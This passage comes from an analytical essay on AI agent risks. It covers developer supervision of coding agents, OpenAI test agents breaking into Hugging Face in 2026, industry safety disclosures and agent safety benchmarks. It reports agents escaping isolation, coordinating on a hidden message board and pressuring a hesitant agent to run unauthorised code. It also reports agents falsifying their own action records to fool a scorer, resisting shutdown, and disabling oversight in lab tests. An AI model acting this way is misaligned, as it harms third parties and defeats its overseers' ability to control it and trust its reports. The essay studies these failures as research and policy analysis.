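The last of these is the most worrying, because it reduces scrutiny where the person is least likely to notice a mistake. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. Reliance on plans also raises a concern about features like Plan Mode. Approving a plan is a sensible way to set a direction, but it doesn't show that the agent followed the plan.

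Some developers were stricter, and one read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, which seems reasonable if nobody will depend on the result. Even willing reviewers found the work difficult because they understood the agent's code less well than their own. One spent a long time trying to change a font size. When an agent fixed one mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

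Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than a person can check. That is fair to the developers, but it doesn't make the shortcuts safe, and the researchers leave open which ones people should accept. Their evidence is also limited. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements discouraged others from taking part. The study relies on developers' own accounts of their work and doesn't count the errors they missed. It also concerns small tasks in well-funded firms, and supervision is probably harder when an agent works for hours.

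### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to be working separately, without access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report an outside inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a research organisation.

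OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so many of the tasks may have been impossible. Almost all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only.

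Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI says the effort was useless because its scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to get around.

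The agents' written reasoning shows that this wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Wijk and colleagues found agents acknowledging that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joining in because it might help the others. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in uncertain situations, but pausing protects people only if a person, rather than another agent, tells it whether to continue.

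Human oversight also failed, and for longer than the attack lasted. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The company repaired the affected system and resumed its tests, and by July 8 the agents had found another way to leave messages. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI's alarm didn't go off until July 19, and the company connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

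Nobody could have supervised those agents by reading along. At ten seconds each, 70,000 messages would take one person nearly five working weeks. A second AI system could read faster, but it might be misled. When Wijk and colleagues used AI models to analyse the agents' records, the models were often swayed by the agents' reasoning. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small and meant to deceive the scorer, not people, but a human reviewer would have read the same false record.

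The break-in is strong evidence that oversight can fail, even at a company that knows far more about its models than its customers do. It is also evidence of a limited kind of escape. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the tests and quarantine the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model. This probably wasn't a loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, because OpenAI could regain control. The incident provides almost no evidence about dependence.

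It also can't show how ordinary products behave, because few customers set thousands of agents to work on impossible hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products, and claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, though it is the company's own judgement after the event.

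There are also reasons not to dismiss the incident as a one-off. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part too, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one research model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, including escaping from sandboxes, faking results and trying to cover their tracks. Most of the largest American developers had given METR access to their best internal models for that work. The cases therefore show that several companies had the problem, but they involve agents the companies used internally and don't show how often customers would encounter it.

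The investigators looking into the break-in spent only six days at OpenAI, focused on one week in July, and gave the company the right to remove non-public information from their account. They say they took no payment and that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The Indian Express still questioned whether the public had the full story, since the trouble had begun two months before the attack.

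### Reasons for doubt

Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026, five months before the break-in, and reported that experts disagreed widely about escape. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They judged that systems at the time posed no immediate risk of severe outcomes.

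The evidence then came mostly from laboratories, and doubters could raise many objections to it. Models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. In one study, researchers gave a model what they said were its own code and weights, and it copied them to new servers. But models that misbehaved in such tests usually failed in basic ways, or the researchers caught them. The models couldn't reliably complete steps they would need to keep running on their own, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers.

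The July incident weakens some of these objections. The agents were told to hack a test program, but nobody told them to attack another company, so researchers' prompting can't explain everything. Bengio and colleagues had also written that agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't work independently for long. By pooling their work, the agents at OpenAI kept a campaign going for days, which a test of one agent at a time might not have predicted.

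Other parts of the incident support the doubters. The agents misjudged the test they were trying to cheat and sometimes interfered with one another. The investigators traced most of the activity to the agents trying to get a passing score, which is very different from planning to escape OpenAI's control. The evidence on monitoring is mixed. If OpenAI is right that its production guardrails would have caught the agents, good monitoring may well be possible. But a company still has to switch it on, and OpenAI ran a dangerous test with less protection than it gives its customers.

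Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, describes the attack as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. The claim that it might be the last depends on a forecast of how quickly models will improve and how well companies will contain them, and one incident isn't enough to confirm that forecast.

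### Dependence

The ability to shut an agent down doesn't help a society that can't manage without it. Chan and colleagues called the extreme case collective disempowerment, which can happen without any agent escaping. Shavit and colleagues asked how realistic it was that an agent could become so embedded in critical infrastructure, perhaps unintentionally, that shutting it down would be prohibitively expensive. They also feared that people would lose the expertise to take over.

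Small studies suggest how that loss could begin. In one that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI assistance three months after its introduction. The developer who struggled to change a font size had a similar problem soon after an agent wrote the program. Some researchers go further and argue that people who lose the habit of making decisions will also become worse at overseeing the systems that decide for them. Bengio and colleagues consider effects on that scale highly speculative, and a decline in one clinical skill is a much smaller loss than a country becoming unable to run its hospitals.

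Organisations can test for dependence on agents more cheaply than for escape. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff trust AI too much. A bank could go further and switch off its lending agents for one day each quarter to see whether its employees could still process applications. The bank would have to pay people to practise work that agents normally do, so a competitor that skipped the exercise would have lower costs.

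## What developers prioritise in practice, and whether the charge of underplaying is fair

Product teams can ignore risks named in the guidance and take seriously risks it leaves out. They usually work to a deadline, and few will reread a white paper before deciding whether to work on a problem that no customer has complained about. A bank makes the same kind of choice on a larger scale when it pays its staff to practise working without agents.

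### Interviews with 35 product developers

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. All had worked on agents with real users, in fields such as customer support, banking and legal compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft wrote most of the guidance, so these interviews with IBM product developers can't show what those companies' own staff worry about.

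Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles that most concerned them for their product, from a list that included accountability, fairness and privacy. They then rated how relevant certain risks were under each principle, using risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue by IBM researchers. In the interview, the developers ranked five risks drawn at random from those they had called relevant. They also drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the team's controls on each side.

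The table shows how many developers raised each of the main concerns.

| Concern | Developers (of 35) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 | An IT agent that is right less than 80% of the time does more harm than good |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Clients in regulated fields want a record of every step |
| Leaks of confidential or personal data | 14 | An agent passes customer data to an outside tool |
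| Damage to connected systems, or attacks on them | 10 | Security staff caught an agent trying to delete a computer's root folder |
| Breaking its own rules | 8 | An agent gets around limits on what it may access |
| Unclear accountability | 8 | Several teams built parts of one system |
| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 | An agent chooses different tools for similar requests |

Job loss and users' privacy were not central concerns for the developers. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the main worries about AI. They attribute the difference to teams looking for risks by asking whether the product would work and whether people would adopt it, questions that rarely bring up unemployment. They don't conclude that the developers were unaware of these harms.

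The finding about privacy needs some care, since 14 developers did worry about leaks. One ranked the exposure of personal data highly because clients always asked about it. Developers seem to have attended to privacy when a paying client demanded it. The finding about jobs may also partly reflect the method. The questionnaire listed job loss under human, social and environmental wellbeing, so a developer who picked three other principles never had to rate it. Developers may have passed over job loss because other problems were more urgent, rather than because they had considered it and decided that it didn't matter.

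### How a risk gets to the top of the list

Developers ranked a risk highly if it threatened something the business already measured. Fourteen talked about how well the agent did its task, 13 about whether people would use it, and 12 about failures after launch. Eleven mentioned legal penalties, including those under the EU's AI Act and its data protection law. One developer put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust, saying that work was "much longer along the road map".

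The developers' answers about the law are encouraging for critics who want regulation. A fine makes harm to strangers a cost to the company, and the developers treated it that way. Without a fine or similar penalty, precautions had to compete with other priorities. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work that precautions require, and 12 said precautions could make the agent less useful.

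Eight developers raised unclear accountability as a risk, but 15 described risks they thought were at least partly somebody else's responsibility. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and left regulatory matters to the organisation. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that owned the tool had other priorities. Developers also disagreed about how much responsibility users have. One thought an office worker was to blame if the tool worked badly, while another said no company should fire an employee for an agent's mistake.

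All of this happened inside one company, and most of these teams belonged to the same deployer, so OpenAI's division of duties among the model developer, the deployer and the user wouldn't have helped much. The developers knew that responsibility was unclear, and some of them added to the confusion by defining their own jobs narrowly.

The study is limited to one company, relies on what people said about their own work, and recruited developers who had already dealt with risks. IBM staff coded the interviews, although colleagues outside the company helped develop the findings. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software, so a company with neither might well do worse.

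### Builders already reduce autonomy

Developers most often made agents safer by making them less autonomous. Fifteen restricted the agent's possible actions or answers in advance, eight limited its tools, seven had a person approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One team replaced a flexible agent with a fixed workflow, which moved its product down the five-level scale proposed by Mitchell and colleagues.

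Critics argue that people should give agents less freedom, and what builders do in practice supports them. Builders regularly restrict their agents, though mostly to make products reliable enough to sell. But freedom also attracts customers. One developer described the question as how much freedom to give users without letting them "shoot themselves in the foot". A team whose agent works well has less reason to restrict it, even if it could do serious harm to someone else.

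Many teams used a second language model to check the agent's work, but 17 developers worried that such controls were themselves inconsistent. One called this kind of check "another point of failure". Another developer, who had relied on a disclaimer about possible mistakes, described it as "just giving up".

### What companies disclose about their agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, the latest edition, gives a wider but less detailed view. Staufer and colleagues recorded what was public about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Four of them (13%) had published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The Index's *Further Details* lists the same four as the only ones among the 13 most autonomous agents to disclose any such evaluation. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack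 basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes basic safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging".

Several entries in the index correspond to practices OpenAI recommended in 2023, so the index gives a rough idea of how far the industry has documented those practices.

| OpenAI's 2023 advice | What the public documents for the 30 agents show |
|---|---|
| Test the agent before relying on it | 5 disclose results from the company's own safety tests, and 3 document testing by outsiders |
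| Limit what it can do | 9 describe a sandbox or similar isolation, and 9 describe no guardrails |
| Let users see what it does | 10 show detailed actions and reasoning, and 6 more show a summary of the reasoning |
| Make it traceable | 1 signs its web requests so that a site can verify them, and 6 resemble ordinary human web traffic |
| Let users stop it | 20 document a way to pause or stop, and 4 act autonomously with no documented way |

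An empty entry means only that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public. A company might test its agent thoroughly and publish none of the results. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the record, and only four sent substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so they can't show whether disclosure has improved.

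The pattern of gaps matches the IBM interviews. Business agents lacked 66% of the safety information that Staufer and colleagues looked for, compared with 44% for chat products. But companies published what buyers wanted to see, and only five of the 30 agents lacked documented compliance standards, such as the security certificates that corporate customers often ask for.

The companies that wrote the guidance disclosed more than most. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while agents from Manus and Moonshot AI, two smaller developers, had information in one. Critics who concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be criticising the companies that disclose the most and paying less attention to the products with the least information.

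Large developers still depend on others to put safeguards in place. Platforms for building agents, including OpenAI's AgentKit, generally make guardrails optional. Staufer and colleagues illustrate the result with HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses set up agents from templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without it.

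### Which risks researchers test

Developers need some way to tell whether a precaution works, and ten of the IBM developers said they struggled to assess risks. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, might help. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave and sorts them into ten kinds of risk, with some benchmarks counted under more than one.

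| Risk | Benchmarks with this focus | Something a benchmark might test |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | Whether agents secretly agree on prices |
| Memory | 7 | Whether planted text takes effect in a later task |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | Whether a model sabotages its own shutdown |
| Privacy | 6 | Whether an agent reveals information it should keep secret |
| Prompt injection | 5 | Whether an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email |
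| Tool misuse | 5 | Whether an agent does damage during ordinary work |
| Misuse | 4 | Whether an agent commits fraud when a user asks |
| Misalignment | 4 | Whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target |
| Physical and wider surroundings | 3 | Whether a household robot follows a dangerous order |
| Robustness | 0 | Whether an agent behaves consistently when the wording changes |

Loss of control has more benchmarks than misuse, so researchers have hardly neglected it. In one, covering 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials. In another, the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aim, fell from 59% to 3% when researchers removed a single tool. Results this sensitive to the setup are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks also ran in simulated or isolated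 settings, and only five ran in more realistic conditions.

Different tests also rank the safety of the same models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. The result was 0.10. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and they cover only three of the ten risks. Still, if a company publishes one good score, readers can't tell whether it is the company's best.

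None of the ten categories covers diffused responsibility, job loss or the concentration of power. Li and colleagues mention legal liability in their description of risks from an agent's surroundings, but all three benchmarks in that category test robots or other agents in household settings. These gaps exist partly because a benchmark scores what an agent does on a task, so it can't measure whether someone harmed by the agent knows whom to sue.

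An auditor could test responsibility in another way, by giving an investigator the records of a simulated accident and seeing whether the investigator can work out who approved the agent's permissions. This would test the company and its records, so a better model wouldn't necessarily improve the result. Until such tests exist, a team that manages its risks by watching benchmark scores will not see the risk that responsibility can't be traced.

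### What can be said for the developers

Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI knew the outside work and used it. When they warn that blame may fall on someone who couldn't have prevented a harm, they cite Cobbe and colleagues on supply chains and Elish's paper on moral crumple zones. They also thank Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work on humans in the loop they cite. They say they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and they don't want to push the discussion too strongly in any direction. That was a reasonable position for a company to take in 2023, when few agents were in use.

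Google DeepMind went further with *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study led by Iason Gabriel. It takes up many of the outsiders' themes, including cooperation among assistants, unequal access and economic effects, so at least one developer has considered such harms.

The developers can also argue that instructions for builders have to be narrower than an account of everything that might go wrong. A team working on a customer-support agent can make it check a caller's identity before opening an account, but the team can't decide what happens to call-centre workers across the country. A paragraph about unemployment in the team's manual might be true without giving anyone on the team something to act on.

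### What can be said for the critics

A manual's narrow scope only partly explains why it leaves out jobs, because product teams do make some choices that affect them. The support team could build an agent that answers customers by itself or one that drafts replies for staff to check. The two products might use the same model and have very different effects on employment. A manual could at least make the team aware of this choice.

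The interviews also suggest that publishing a list of risks achieves little by itself. IBM researchers wrote the AI Risk Atlas, which names unclear accountability, job loss and harm to workers' dignity. Yet nine of the developers said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities. One said there were "zero resources available". Lee and colleagues didn't assess how well IBM's governance covered agents, so the resources may have existed without reaching the teams, but the effect on a developer with a deadline is much the same. DeepMind's long study has a similar problem, because a customer can follow Google's security advice in full without encountering most of the study's themes.

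The companies that describe agent risk also sell agents, and the risks they describe most fully, such as hijacking and expensive mistakes, are ones that would drive customers away. This doesn't prove that self-interest shaped their guidance, because those risks are also among the easiest for a company to reduce. A better test is how a company treats a precaution that it can take alone, at little cost, and that mostly helps people who aren't its customers.

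Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system is a precaution of this kind. Twenty-one of the 30 agents in the index had no documented policy of doing so by default, and business platforms generally left it to their customers. Twenty had a documented way for users to stop the agent. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because someone who opens a chatbot usually knows what it is, but they suggest that developers prioritise protecting users over protecting strangers.

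OpenAI's record on this test is mixed. It proposed identifying agents in 2023 and later acted on the idea. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its web requests, which lets a website verify where a request came from. But the signature shows only that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, whereas the identifier in the white paper would have held information about the person behind the agent. A shop harmed by an agent's behaviour would know to complain to OpenAI, but not which user had sent the agent.

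The charge that developers underplay risks is strongest for harms to outsiders that a single company could reduce, if the test is whether each risk is matched with a practice and a responsible party. The charge is weaker for unemployment, which no company could prevent by following better instructions, and for loss of control, which the large developers do test for, even if advice to product teams now includes little about it.

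### Where the two camps overlap

Hugging Face, the source of the firmest outside position, also distributes a library for building agents. The AI Agent Index leaves out such frameworks, so it doesn't show how Hugging Face compares with the companies its researchers criticise. A company can gain from warning about its competitors' products as well as from playing down the dangers of its own. That doesn't make the warning wrong, but readers should be equally suspicious of both.

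Many of the people involved also work together. In 2023 Shavit, Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the white paper, worked on a paper about regulating advanced AI with Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and others. Kolt and Anderljung later worked with Alan Chan on IDs for AI systems. Gillian Hadfield and Seth Lazar, whose advice the white paper acknowledges, wrote with Chan about infrastructure for agents. Kolt also co-wrote the AI Agent Index, whose criteria for what counts as an agent come partly from Chan's 2023 paper and partly from work that Gabriel co-wrote.

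A document's intended reader is therefore a better guide to what it will cover than its author's employer. OpenAI's staff discussed job loss and systems that nobody could shut down when they wrote for policymakers and scholars, but the company discussed filters and refunds when it wrote for product teams.

### What the outside accounts underplayed

The outside accounts also have gaps. The four main kinds of harm in Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper don't include an attacker hijacking an agent. OpenAI named that risk the same year but offered no practice for it. Mitchell and colleagues discuss it, and the multi-agent report covers attacks that spread between agents, but the companies' security teams have described the attacks in much more detail. Eight of the 30 agents in the index had known incidents or reported security concerns, and the documented incidents were concentrated in browser agents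 and mostly involved prompt injection. Security researchers look for such flaws, and 18 of the agents have programmes for reporting them, so the record probably overstates their share of all harm. Hijacking is still the kind of harm with the best evidence in products that people use.

Outsiders also offered builders few practical remedies. Telling a team to keep meaningful human control doesn't help much if the team can't tell whether its controls work. One developer of a legal compliance agent said there was almost no way to say whether an answer was correct. Another team made sure that everything its agent did "can be undone", but for some agents that is impossible. Outsiders could have asked which actions an agent should take only if someone can reverse them, a middle ground between a ban and a general call for oversight. Chan's later work on identifiers and on ways to undo an agent's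 actions begins to fill this gap.

The largest gap is in data on how often harm occurs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy but give no rates, and much of the evidence about groups of agents comes from simulations. The index counts products with known problems, and the benchmarks count failures in tests. None of these measures how likely an agent is to harm someone in a day's ordinary work.

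Suppose two agents each do a million jobs a day. One causes harm once in 100,000 jobs, or ten times a day, and the other once in ten million, or about once every ten days. If newspapers report one case from each, the agents look equally dangerous. Outsiders aren't entirely to blame for missing the difference, because only the companies running the agents know how many jobs went well. But critics have mostly asked companies to report incidents, and incident counts don't show how often an agent causes harm per job unless companies also report the number of jobs.
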